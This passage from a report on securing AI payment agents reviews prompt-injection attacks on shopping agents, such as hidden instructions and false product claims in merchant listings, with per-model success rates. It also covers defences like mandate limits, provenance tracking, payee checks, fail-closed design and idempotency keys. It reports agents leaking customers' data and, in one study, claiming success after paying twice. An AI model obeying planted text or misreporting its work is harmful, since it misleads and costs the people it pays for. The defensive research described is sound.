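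In ten trials without an attack, the agent ranked sensible products first. The researchers then hid instructions in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six, the result clearly contradicted the user's request. In a different attack, a malicious user tried to persuade the agent to reveal other customers' data. The agent revealed data in two of ten trials and made partial attempts in three more.

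This is a small study of one task on one model. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 51%. Ranking first also didn't complete a purchase, since the user still had to approve the cart. The data leak was a failure of ordinary access control, because the credential provider should not have released another customer's details however the agent asked. Still, the ranking result is strong enough to establish the main point. None of the attacks had to break a signature, because they all took effect before anybody signed.

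Louck and colleagues went much further, using the released code for version 0.2. They assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant, and tested the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models, which AP2's sample agents use by default.

- Hidden instructions made the agent look up another customer's payment methods in 90% of 50 trials.
- Hidden instructions corrupted the cart in 56% of 50 trials, for example by adding an item or changing a price.
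- A false statement of fact, such as a claim that a dearer product had replaced the cheaper one, changed the agent's choice in 73.3% of 90 trials on the newer default model.

The researchers reached these rates after improving the wording over three rounds. In the first round, the two kinds of hidden instruction worked only 32% and 14% of the time, so the final rates apply to an attacker who takes the time to refine the wording.

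The false statement is the hardest to defend against because, like the false news given to trading agents, it contains no command. In the pump example, a supplier might write that the €6,000 model has been discontinued and replaced by the €9,200 model. The agent then buys a real product at its advertised price, within every limit. This attack succeeded against all 17 Google models in the study, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and the older Flash-Lite model resisted it better than its successor. It succeeded 41.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude often checked availability with the merchant before recommending anything, which suggests that developers can train this kind of caution.

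Google's own consumer assistant responded differently to the claim depending on where it appeared. It rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When it fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of the 12 trials on a page without the sentence. The assistant only recommended products and did not pay for anything.

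### How much the constraints help

AP2's designers assume in their security document that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and they rely on the conditions in the mandate to limit the damage. That works only if somebody fills in the conditions. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations. With that agent, the customer's only protection is reviewing the final order, which doesn't show the cheaper product that the agent passed over.

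The sample agent for absent users sets an amount range and a list of payees. Louck and colleagues applied these two conditions to successful attacks they had collected from 27 models.

| What the attack achieved | Cases | Effect of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the advertised price rejected all of them |
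| Unwanted item added, total unchanged | 597 | Neither condition rejected any |
| Dearer product chosen | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them; a generous budget would not |

The researchers ran the checks on recorded results rather than live purchases, but the logic is simple enough that live purchases should give the same results. The conditions protect well against theft and overcharging but do little to prevent a poor choice within a generous limit. Under a €10,000 mandate, for example, an agent could still buy the €9,200 pump when the €6,000 one would do.

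Louck and colleagues propose additional checks. One compares the cart with a stored copy of the products as the merchant displayed them, which would catch the unwanted item. Another asks the customer to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This second check flagged all 68 manipulated carts in their test. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product, namely all those without a budget.

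The rule skips the question when the customer has stated a budget, because it treats the budget as permission to spend that much. Louck and colleagues present this as a way to avoid needless prompts, but it reopens the gap. If the director sets a budget of €10,000, the rule allows the €9,200 pump whether she would have preferred it or a false claim led the agent to it. The rule also needs a reliable list of matching products, which is easier to supply in a test than for industrial pumps. The same team designed both the attacks and the defence, so an independent trial would be useful.

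Louck and colleagues reported the payment-method leak through Google's reward programme for security flaws. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the fix depended on another component, and the leak still worked on the current sample code when Louck and colleagues published in September 2026. Google was still reviewing the false-claim attack, which the researchers had reported separately.

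## Checking the payee and the purpose of a payment

Limits and consent don't establish that the French firm owes the amount on an invoice. An invoice for €9,200 can be within the firm's limits, name an approved supplier and fall under a mandate the finance director signed, even though the goods never arrived.

A purpose check looks for evidence, independent of the agent's own explanation, that a payment serves the purpose the principal authorized. The invoice agent is authorized to pay for things the firm ordered and received. If the agent writes "goods delivered" in its proposal, it may have copied the words from the invoice. A warehouse worker's entry in the stock system is independent evidence that the goods arrived.

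The authorisation token already covers the purpose stated in the proposal. In an individual Internet-Draft, *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, Das (2026) warns that an agent authorised to pay invoices could use that authority to run payroll. Das suggests that the token also cover the invoice reference, but this would not prevent it from covering a fake invoice.

Payments can also be wrong as a practice even when each one is correct. Tallam warns that a series of permitted actions may change a business process without anyone's authorisation. For example, if the agent pays every bill on arrival when suppliers allow 30 days, each payment settles a real debt, but the firm loses a month of free credit that nobody decided to give up.

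### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

Accountants have long used three-way matching, which compares an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Suppose the firm ordered 40 filters at €230 each, including tax. The authorisation service can calculate the most it should pay:

maximum = order price × min(quantity ordered, quantity received) − amount already paid

If all 40 filters arrived and the firm has paid nothing yet, the maximum is €9,200 and the invoice passes. If only 30 arrived, the maximum is €6,900. If all 40 arrived but the firm has already paid a €4,000 deposit, the maximum is €5,200, so the service would reject the full payment if the agent overlooked the deposit. A reminder that the agent mistakes for a second bill also fails, because the maximum is zero after the first payment. Payments in progress have to count as paid, for the same reason that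 they count towards the daily limit.

A model can still read the invoice, since comparing it with the purchase order and delivery record will usually catch a misread total. But the agent must not be able to write those two records. If it creates a missing purchase order from the invoice, the two will match even when the invoice is wrong. The firm also needs different people to place orders and confirm deliveries, or one dishonest employee could falsify both records.

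Many bills don't fit this method. Rent and electricity have no delivery note, so the service has to compare them with a contract or a meter reading. Deposits are paid before delivery, so they need their own rule. Firms also tend to allow small differences, such as for transport costs. A supplier who knew of a 2% tolerance could add €184 to a €9,200 bill.

### Checking who owns the account

An invoice that is correct in every other respect can still carry a criminal's account number. Until recently, EU law treated a transfer as correctly executed if the money reached the account number on the payment order, and did not require banks to check the name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) introduced a name check for ordinary and instant transfers in euros. Since 9 October 2025, banks in euro countries have had to offer this check for free before the payer authorises the transfer.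 The payer's bank asks the payee's bank, which knows who holds the account, whether the name matches.

The Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) lists the four possible answers to a verification of payee (VOP) check. The last column shows how an invoice platform might respond.

| Answer | What the payer learns | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | Continue with the other checks |
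| Close match | The account holder's name | Accept a name already recorded for this supplier, otherwise ask a person |
| No match | A warning that the money may reach somebody else | Refuse |
| Check not possible | The same warning | Hold the payment |

This check would catch the hidden line in the supplier's PDF if the agent submitted the real supplier's name with the attacker's account number. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes the same fraud, in which a criminal keeps a familiar payee name and replaces the account number. Latvia's central bank processed 57.4 million requests in five months. In a survey, 68% of the population had noticed the check, and half of those said that such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers. The survey result is encouraging, but it is self-reported and doesn't separate fraud from typing errors.

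Under the regulation, the bank's warning must not prevent a payer from authorising a transfer. This makes sense when a person can read the warning and decide, but an agent might dismiss it, particularly if the invoice includes the line "our bank may show a different name". The authorisation service should therefore get the result of the bank's check before it issues a token, and the agent should not be able to override that result.

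Businesses may also opt out of the payee check when they send many orders as a package, as they often do to pay bills. If an invoice platform uses this option, none of the payees in the batch are checked. Some platforms are payment initiation providers, which are regulated firms that place orders with the customer's bank. If such a platform supplies the payee's details, the regulation makes it responsible for their accuracy.

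Few payment providers outside the euro area take part in the European Payments Council's payee verification scheme. The council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) counts 25, compared with 2,743 in euro countries, although 580 providers outside the euro area take part in the council's scheme for ordinary euro transfers. EU countries outside the euro have until July 2027 to comply. The council was also consulting on extending the verification scheme to other currencies and to countries outside the European Economic Area, in a version planned for November 2027.

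False alarms are a bigger everyday problem. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* says that banks have no standard way of comparing names, that aliases and shortened names cause trouble, and that the check may cover only a main account and not its sub-accounts. Customers who often see mismatches may learn to ignore them. According to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*, the service that most French banks use found a full or partial match for 80% of 180 million transactions in its first month.

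Suppose the other 20% were all warnings, and a platform handled 10,000 invoices, ten of which had a criminal's account number. The check would flag those ten and about 2,000 honest bills, so only about one warning in 200 would indicate fraud. In practice, that proportion should be higher for suppliers the firm already knows. The platform can check each account when it adds the supplier and record the exact name the bank holds, so a later mismatch means that something has changed.

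A match between the payee's name and the account proves very little if the attacker chose both. An attacker might claim on a fake invoice that "Northline Collections" now collects the supplier's debts, and list an account that a company of that name really holds, so the bank would correctly report a match. The platform should therefore send the bank the name from its supplier register, never the one on the invoice.

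### A new bank account in an email

Suppose the filters have arrived and the €9,200 invoice is genuine, but an email says that the supplier has changed banks. Everything matches except the account. The Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL lists invoice redirection among the frauds in which the payer is tricked into giving a technically valid payment instruction. The European Central Bank reports that payment service users bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because of scams like these.

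The agent may report the new account, but this should only open a request to change the register. An employee then calls the supplier on a phone number the firm already had, because a fraudster may answer the number in the email. The platform checks the new account against the supplier's registered name, and a second employee approves the change. The service accepts a payment to that account only after these steps are complete.

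In the meantime the firm can hold the bill or pay the old account. If the old account is closed, the transfer will normally come back, and the supplier will be paid a few days late. If the email is fraudulent and the firm pays the new account, it may lose €9,200. So the firm should keep the old details until it has confirmed the new ones, even though most suppliers who announce a change are telling the truth.

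### Keeping the invoice from choosing the payee

These checks test the payments that the agent proposes. Provenance tracking instead works inside the agent's software, labelling each piece of data with its origin and restricting its use. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe to use for deciding who receives an email. Likewise, an invoice may safely supply a description for bookkeeping but must not supply the payee's account details.

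CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others published in 2025, is the best-known system of this type. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, it splits the work between two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside documents, and writes a short program. The second reads the documents but has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where every value came from and can apply rules before each tool call. If an employee asks the agent to pay supplier S-114's latest invoice, the program might be:

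```
doc     = read_file("invoice.pdf")        # untrusted
amount  = extract(doc, "amount due")      # untrusted
account = register_account("S-114")       # trusted
pay_supplier(account, amount)
```

The hidden line in the PDF can't add a second payment, because the first model finished the program before anything opened the PDF. The line can still corrupt a value the program uses. If the program had taken the account from the PDF, it would have run the right steps and still paid the attacker. To prevent that, `pay_supplier` must accept only accounts from the register. The amount has to come from the invoice, so three-way matching must check it.

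Invoices that arrive without an employee's request are harder to handle because the invoice also determines which supplier to look up. Strict tracking would treat the resulting account as untrusted and block every such payment. The firm could make an exception when the invoice names an approved supplier with an unpaid order. At worst, text planted in the invoice could then make the firm pay a different genuine debt.

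### What provenance tracking stops, and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL and their own agent, Randori, on the 16 AgentDojo banking tasks. They ran each task three times per model, using two models for CaMeL and three for Randori. The attack counts for CaMeL cover only the runs that finished.

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
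|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, data rules off | 32 and 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, data rules on | 18 of 48 with each model | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, data rules on | 31 to 36 of 48 | 2 of 1,296 |

Turning on CaMeL's rules stopped the last few attacks but cut completed tasks by almost half. At the resulting completion rate, a platform with 1,000 invoices would have to send about 625 to its staff. Randori avoids most of this loss by letting the plan include permission to use a particular untrusted value, set before the agent reads anything untrusted. Garby and colleagues call this endorsement. Without it, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. These figures are rough because there were only 16 different tasks.

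Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking endorsement stopped the attack, but it also stops the agent from doing what the user asked. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of the whole approach, and CaMeL's designers likewise excluded such cases from what their system defends against. A request to "pay this bill" is nearly the same task. Provenance tracking can establish that the amount came from the PDF, but confirming that the firm owes it requires checking the order and the delivery record.

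The tracking can be flawed. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into text, so an attacker's account number could lose its label before it reached the payment function. They have machine-checked proofs that their own interpreter tracks labels correctly. Even so, a plan that uses endorsement deliberately gives up part of that protection, and a developer can defeat it by mislabeling a data source.

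Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a different set of models, with its data rules off. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test, CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show any benefit for that model. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

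They also found that protection can be lost when one agent passes data to another. In their demonstration, one CaMeL agent read a database containing a planted instruction, a second put the result into a message, and a third treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed private data to an outsider. On the invoice platform, an agent that reads the mailbox could pass a fraudster's words to the payment agent in the same way. The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced attack success to zero in their test but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on the industrial set.

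Strict tracking can leave an agent stuck once it has read anything untrusted, and some newer work tries to recover the lost usefulness. *APPA* (2026) lets the agent inspect untrusted material separately and guides it to a permitted route when a rule blocks it. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. An agent whose single model reads everything is harder to track, because the model may rewrite a planted sentence or let it influence a later choice. The tool in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tries to reconstruct such influence after a run, which could help an investigator but would be too late to stop a transfer.

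### Payment purpose and purpose limitation

A payment's purpose is the reason money leaves an account, but "purpose" has another meaning in data protection law. Under the purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them.

An agent that reuses transaction data for a new purpose may break the law even if every payment it made was correct. Suppose an agent that pays invoices reads a year of bank statements to look for duplicate payments. The statements also show salaries and an employee's reimbursed medical costs. It may be unlawful for the agent to use those entries later to answer a manager's question about staff. A household agent could create a similar problem by using pharmacy purchases to choose an insurer.

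Verifying a payee can also disclose personal data, because the payer sees the account holder's name when the name they entered is a close match. The European Union's 2024 regulation treats processing people's names and account numbers to prevent fraud and detect errors as proportionate. That doesn't entitle a platform to build and sell a directory of account holders. The GDPR protects individuals, so it covers a self-employed plumber's account number but normally not a limited company's.

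Provenance labels can help here as well. If the software records that a salary entry was received for duplicate checking, a rule can keep it out of other tasks. A lawyer still has to decide which new uses are compatible with the original purpose, based on factors such as how closely the uses are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person.

### Purposes that code can't settle

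A single invoice can cover purchases made for different purposes. Suppose the €9,200 invoice contains €8,700 of filters and €500 of garden furniture for a manager's home. The invoice would pass a check of its total and supplier. Matching each line with an order would expose the furniture, unless the manager had ordered it in the firm's name. The service can hold the invoice or, if the supplier accepts part payment, release €8,700. It shouldn't let the agent decide that the furniture is probably for the office.

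Vague instructions leave even more undecided. If a parent gives an agent €600 a month for "household needs", milk clearly qualifies, but a games console may or may not. Approving only supermarkets doesn't solve the problem, because supermarkets sell consoles, as well as gift cards that a thief can resell. Tang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to "relax drawdown checks for institutional accounts after-hours" (a drawdown is a fall from an earlier peak). The instruction doesn't specify over what period to measure the fall, what proves that an account is institutional or how to reverse the change, so different agents may turn it into different rules.

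Tang and colleagues would allow rules to be proposed in conversation but require validation before they take effect. For the household, the agent could propose a rule that allows groceries, cleaning products and medicines from named shops, excludes gift cards, and requires it to ask about anything else. Once the parent approves the rule, code can check most purchases against it. The agent will interrupt more often, but the parent decides what it may buy before any money is spent.

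Sometimes a list is not enough. If the €9,200 is for a consultant's advice, software can confirm that a report arrived and that the responsible manager accepted it, but a person has to judge whether the report is what the firm asked for. The service can require that person's decision and record who made it.

### Whether a second model may judge purpose

A second model could read the order, the invoice and the correspondence and detect, for example, that a florist has billed for hydraulic filters, which rules written in advance might miss. The model could also help against the attack that defeated Randori, because stopping it requires a person or system to recognise that the payment request in the file looks wrong.

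But Garby and colleagues point out that asking a model whether a text looks like an attack guarantees nothing, because attackers can adapt to each detector. So the second model should only be able to hold a payment or refer it to a person for review, as with the fraud models discussed earlier.

Even with that restriction, the check can create extra work for staff. If it wrongly held 2% of a platform's 20,000 monthly invoices, staff would have 400 more bills to review each month. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many bad payments it catches that matching and payee verification miss. A platform can find out by testing it on past invoices mixed with some realistic fakes before letting it hold any payments.

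## Failing closed: missing checks, timeouts and unknown outcomes

The daily limit, the payee check and the purchase-order match run on separate systems, and eventually one of them will fail to respond. Suppose the €9,200 invoice arrives while the bank's payee check is down. An authorisation service that fails closed holds the payment until the check works again. A service that fails open pays as if the check had passed. If the invoice has an attacker's account number on it, the money goes to the attacker with no check that the name matches the account.

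### Denial by default

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic argument for refusing by default in 1975, in the same list of principles as complete mediation, and credited the idea to Edward Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They argued that a system should deny access by default and grant it only for a specific reason, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an employee forgets to add a real supplier to the approved list, the payment fails, the supplier complains and the firm finds the error. If the platform instead kept a list of known fraudsters and an employee forgot to add one, the payment would go through and look normal.

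Designs for agents have adopted the same rule. Tallam's design stops an action if a required control is unavailable, can't read an instruction, or has a constraint that conflicts with the action. Gong and colleagues' design also stops an action when the service can't verify the mandate, the current policy, a required approval or the quality of the information.

Tallam lets some slow checks finish after the action, and the system undoes the action if they fail. This is reasonable for an edit to a draft contract, but it doesn't work for an instant transfer, so any check that could change the decision has to finish before the executor contacts the bank.

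Failing open also gives criminals a reason to attack the checks. Someone who overloaded the payee check would get their fake invoice paid without that check. If the service fails closed, the same attack stops payments. This can still hurt a firm, but the money stays in its account.

### What counts as a missing check

A check is missing whenever the service lacks a current, readable answer, even if some system has replied.

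| What the service has | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The payee check doesn't reply within five seconds | Ask again, then hold the payment |
| A stale answer | The supplier list is last night's copy, and the rules allow one hour | Fetch a current copy or hold |
| An error | The purchase-order system returns a fault code where the order should be | Hold and alert an engineer |
| An unreadable policy | Version 15 of the payment rules won't load | Hold, even though version 14 still works |

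Going back to version 14 can be unsafe, because the firm may have written version 15 to remove a supplier after a thief took over its email account.

A stale check result is easy to miss because an old "yes" looks the same as a new one, so each result needs a timestamp and a maximum age. The maximum age depends on what is being checked, since an account balance can be wrong after a few seconds, while a supplier's registered name may stay the same for years.

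Programmers often write software that fails open without intending to. These two lines look almost equivalent:

```
if payee_check != "no match":  pay()    # an error also pays
if payee_check == "match":     pay()    # only a match pays
```

Both lines pay on a match and refuse on a mismatch, but only the first pays when the check returns an error. A test that covers only matches and mismatches won't detect this difference. The empty condition lists in AP2's sample agent fail open in the same way.

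Das adds the case of an approval with no stored record of the checks behind it. The executor should refuse a token if it can't find that record, because otherwise an approval from a faulty program would be enough to move money.

### A timeout before and after the bank receives the order

A timeout is easy to handle before the executor sends the order. The service can repeat a check any number of times because a check only reads information. If the check still hasn't returned an answer by the service's own deadline, the service refuses or holds the payment, and it is clear that no money has moved.

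If no reply arrives after the executor sends an order, the outcome is unknown. *TrustBound* (2026) gives the example of a travel company whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. The payment provider doesn't reply in time, so the company pauses the agent. The payment may still be in the provider's queue and go through minutes later, or it may have already gone through and only the reply was lost. Even with the agent paused, the company still has to find out which payments happened and whether more money can leave under permissions it has already given.

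*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations that can produce the same timeout, followed by the same "not found" when the agent looks for the result. The table applies them to the €9,200 payment and shows how many times the supplier receives the money.

| What the platform does next | The bank never acted and never will | The bank will still pay | The bank has paid, but its records lag |
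|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a new payment | Once | Twice | Twice |
| Repeats the order with its original idempotency key | Once | Once | Once |
| Waits | Not at all | Once | Once |

An idempotency key is a unique label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and execute it only once. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if a valid key protects it or reliable evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without effect and can't take effect later. "Not found" is not such evidence, because all three situations can produce it.

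### How an agent that tries again pays twice

Suppose the bank debits €9,200 but its reply gets lost. The payment tool reports a timeout, and the agent, which still lists the invoice as unpaid, calls the tool again. The second call creates a new proposal, the service issues a new token for it, and the bank debits another €9,200, so the firm has paid €18,400 in total. Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because each payment used its own token.

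The purchase-order match would stop the second payment if the platform still counted the first as in progress. But if the software has recorded the timeout as a failure, the match treats the invoice as unpaid. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) warns that agents' automatic retries and parallel tool calls undermine the usual assumption that an authorisation is used exactly once.

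The best evidence on how often agents do this comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by Li (2026), a Microsoft researcher. Li gave nine recent models tasks on simulated services, such as billing customers, sending emails and announcing software releases, and told them to perform every action exactly once. Li made requests time out or fail in different ways over 25,930 runs, and checked a hidden ledger of what had happened.

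When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the request in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first whether it had gone through. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. But when the original request was still in transit and arrived 90 seconds later, the same six models caused duplicates in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25%. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

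These rates are too pessimistic for payments through a modern card processor, because many of Li's simulated services, such as email, accepted no idempotency key. When a service did accept one, as billing did, the strong models nearly always attached it without being told. Duplicates then fell to 1.5% of the runs in which a request had partly or fully taken effect despite the error. A bank connection without keys would have a rate closer to the 56%.

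Li proves that more careful checking can't solve the problem either. Suppose the platform waits ten minutes, looks for the payment and sends a new one if it isn't there. It has to send a new payment eventually, or an invoice would stay unpaid forever if the bank never received the order. But suppose the bank has queued the order and will execute it after fifteen minutes. After ten minutes, the platform can't distinguish the queued order from a lost one, so it pays again. A longer wait can fail in the same way, unless the bank guarantees that no order can take effect after a certain time.

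When the delay was always 90 seconds, forcing agents to wait two minutes before checking brought the success rate to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait brought it to only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. With idempotency keys on every service, agents reached a 92% success rate in under a minute.

Li also found that an unreliable way to check was worse than none. When the strong models had no record to check, they usually asked a human operator, and they caused duplicates in 13% of the affected runs. When they had an unreliable record, they trusted it and caused duplicates in 28% to 31%. A bank statement that lags by an hour could mislead an invoice agent in the same way.

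Retries may come from a software library rather than the agent, because many libraries repeat a failed web request without telling the program that uses them. In Li's experiment, adding this common default cut the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%. The platform's engineers need to turn off such retries for payments or make sure every repeat uses the original key.

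### Who should choose the idempotency key

A key prevents duplicate payments only if the first attempt and every retry use the same one. In Li's tests with keys available everywhere, agents reused the original key in 432 late-arrival cases, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the agent sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to duplicates.

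Text near the key can also mislead a weaker model. Liu and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that a request had timed out and that it could safely retry with the original key. It did so in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained a useless second key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried safely in only 10 of 40 trials. It used the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in the other 19. Two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, were right every time. The tasks came from software development and the researchers chose the wording themselves, so the result can't be used as a failure rate for payments. But a fraudster could print a "recovery key" on an invoice, and an agent that picks its own keys might use it.

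The executor should therefore create one key per payment, store it before the first attempt and ignore any key the agent suggests. The platform also needs to record when the key expires. Liu and colleagues assumed that the service remembers a key for 24 hours. After that, a bank might treat a repeated order as new, so the platform must stop resending it. A second bank won't recognise the first bank's key, so the platform shouldn't send the €9,200 through the second bank while the outcome of the first payment is unknown.

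### The states of a payment

These rules are easier to enforce if the platform assigns each payment one of eight states and blocks any change of state that isn't listed.

| State | Meaning | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has asked for the payment | Reserved; rejected if a check fails or stays missing |
| Reserved | The service has set aside part of the daily limit | Authorised; rejected |
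| Authorised | The service has issued a token | Submitted; rejected if the token expires unused or the firm withdraws the mandate |
| Submitted | The executor may have sent the order | Settled or rejected on the bank's final word; unknown if no clear reply arrives in time |
| Unknown | The money may or may not have moved | Settled or rejected, but only on the bank's final word |
| Settled | The bank confirms that the payment is final | Reconciled |
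| Rejected | The payment has ended and can't happen later | Reconciled |
| Reconciled | Bank records, invoice and ledger agree | None |

The table doesn't let a payment move from unknown back to proposed, or from unknown to rejected just because time has passed. If the bank confirms only that it has received the order, the payment stays in the submitted state, because that reply isn't final. If the bank rejects the order and the firm still wants to pay, the agent makes a new proposal, which goes through all the checks again and gets a new key.

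"Submitted" means that the executor *may* have sent the order, because no database can record a payment and make a bank act in the same instant. If the executor sends the order and crashes before recording it, it will restart to find an authorised payment with no sign of an order, and might send a second. Das recommends recording the token as used and the payment as pending before sending the order, then recording the result. If the executor crashes after the first step, the record may show an order that was never sent. That is only an inconvenience, since the platform can find out with a status query or by repeating the order under the same key.

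### A bank timeout on the €9,200 payment

The French firm has already paid €18,000 today when the agent proposes the €9,200 payment.

| Time | Event | State | Spent today | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | All checks pass, and the service issues a token valid for one minute | Authorised | €18,000 | €9,200 |
| 10:00:04 | The executor stores the order and its key, then sends it | Submitted | €18,000 | €9,200 |
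| 10:00:34 | No reply after 30 seconds | Unknown | €18,000 | €9,200 |
| 10:00:40 | The executor asks for the order's status; the bank finds no record | Unknown | €18,000 | €9,200 |
| 10:02:00 | The executor repeats the same order with the same key | Unknown | €18,000 | €9,200 |
| 10:02:01 | The bank recognises the key and replies that the payment became final at 10:00:09 | Settled | €27,200 | €0 |

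At 10:00:40 the bank had already paid, but its status records did not yet show the payment. A platform that treated "no record" as a failed payment would have released the €9,200 and let the agent try again. The service instead keeps that amount reserved, leaving €22,800 for other bills, which is correct if the payment went through.

The token expired at 10:01:00, so repeating the order at 10:02:00 needs fresh permission. If the bank never received the first order, the repeat will move the money. The service should therefore check the mandate and the other conditions again before allowing it, but should not reserve another €9,200. If the finance director withdrew the mandate at 10:01, the executor may check the payment's status but must not resend the order.

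If the bank doesn't accept idempotency keys, the executor shouldn't repeat the order. The platform keeps checking the order's status until the bank confirms either that it has paid or that it has rejected the order and won't execute it later. If neither answer arrives by a set time, an employee calls the bank. The supplier may wait another day, but a late payment is usually cheaper than recovering a duplicate payment of €9,200.

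### Stopping an agent that is already paying

Suppose the finance director discovers at 10:00:03 that somebody has taken over a supplier's mailbox, and she presses the emergency stop. What the stop prevents depends on which component it acts on. Pausing the agent prevents new proposals, and withdrawing the mandate makes the authorisation service refuse new tokens. Neither stops the €9,200 payment, because the service issued its token three seconds ago and the executor is about to use it.

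A token that contains everything needed to verify it is quick to use but hard to cancel, because the executor can accept it without checking whether it is still valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) offers a choice between checking a token online each time it is presented and giving it a short life, such as five minutes. Either adds some delay. With five-minute tokens and no online check, the director would have to wait until 10:05 to be sure that no unused token could still move money.

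Das uses a counter for this. Each token records the counter's value at the time the service issued it, and the executor compares that value with the current one just before paying. If the token's value is 4 and the director's stop has raised the counter to 5, the executor refuses to pay. Raising the counter once cancels every unused token. The tokens in Das's example also expire after ten seconds, which limits the harm if a copy of the counter is slow to update. An executor that can't read the counter can't make this check, so it should refuse to pay.

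*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a similar stop, which the system checks at every authorisation so that it takes effect on the agent's next action. According to the paper, this check must be quick because it delays every request, and operators hesitate to use a slow stop. The director also needs to be able to stop payments to one supplier, from one agent or across the whole firm, because she is unlikely to halt 300 good payments over one suspicious email.

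A stop on the platform does not recall an order that the bank already has. The platform should therefore show the user each payment whose status is submitted or unknown, along with the total, so she knows how much money could still leave. It should also list transfers scheduled for a later date, because she may still be able to cancel those at the bank. Status queries must keep running after the stop, because the firm needs them to find out what happened to the payments in progress.

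Gong and colleagues say that a firm needs an explicit policy on how fast a revocation spreads and what happens to tokens already issued. They didn't test either in their prototype. A firm can measure the speed by triggering the stop while a test account sends a stream of small payments, then counting how many still go out.

### Why a refund doesn't undo a payment

Databases can often roll back a change as if it had never happened, but a firm can only compensate for a payment, which means taking a new action to offset it, such as asking for a refund. Tallam proposes that firms sort their agents' actions in advance into those they can offset fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit permission for the last group.

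Suppose the firm pays a dollar invoice twice, at a cost of €9,200 each time, and the supplier returns the second payment a week later. If the dollar has fallen 3% against the euro by then, the firm gets back €8,924 and loses €276, before bank charges. The firm has also gone without the €9,200 for a week, and might have lost most of it if the supplier had gone bankrupt in that time. For this reason, Li counts a double charge even if it is refunded.

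The platform's own refunds can also time out. If the French firm has to return €9,200 that a customer paid by mistake, and its agent repeats the transfer after a lost reply, the firm will return €18,400. Compensating payments therefore need their own keys and the same eight states.

### What failing closed costs

Each required check is another thing that can stop a good payment. If n checks fail independently and each is available a share a of the time, all of them are available together aⁿ of the time. For ten checks at 99.9%:

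0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

About 1% of payments would therefore have a missing check, or roughly 200 a month on a platform with 20,000 monthly invoices. Most would go out later the same day, because a system available 99.9% of the time is down for only about 43 minutes a month. Refusing these payments outright would create more work if somebody had to enter the bills again.

The checks are rarely independent, though. If all ten use the same database, one failure can block every payment, but the total time lost may be closer to 0.1% than to 1%. Running a second copy of each check helps if the copies fail independently. Two such copies, each available 99.9% of the time, would both be down one millionth of the time, and ten such pairs would block about one payment in 100,000. The benefit is much smaller if the copies share a network or receive the same faulty update.

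Removing checks that never change a decision is also worthwhile. If the service looks up a supplier's industry code but no rule uses it, the lookup can only cause delays.

### When refusing does harm

For most invoices, waiting costs almost nothing, but some payments have deadlines. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong when a check is missing, W the loss from making a wrong payment and D the cost of delaying a right one. Paying without the check costs less on average only if

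p × W < (1 − p) × D

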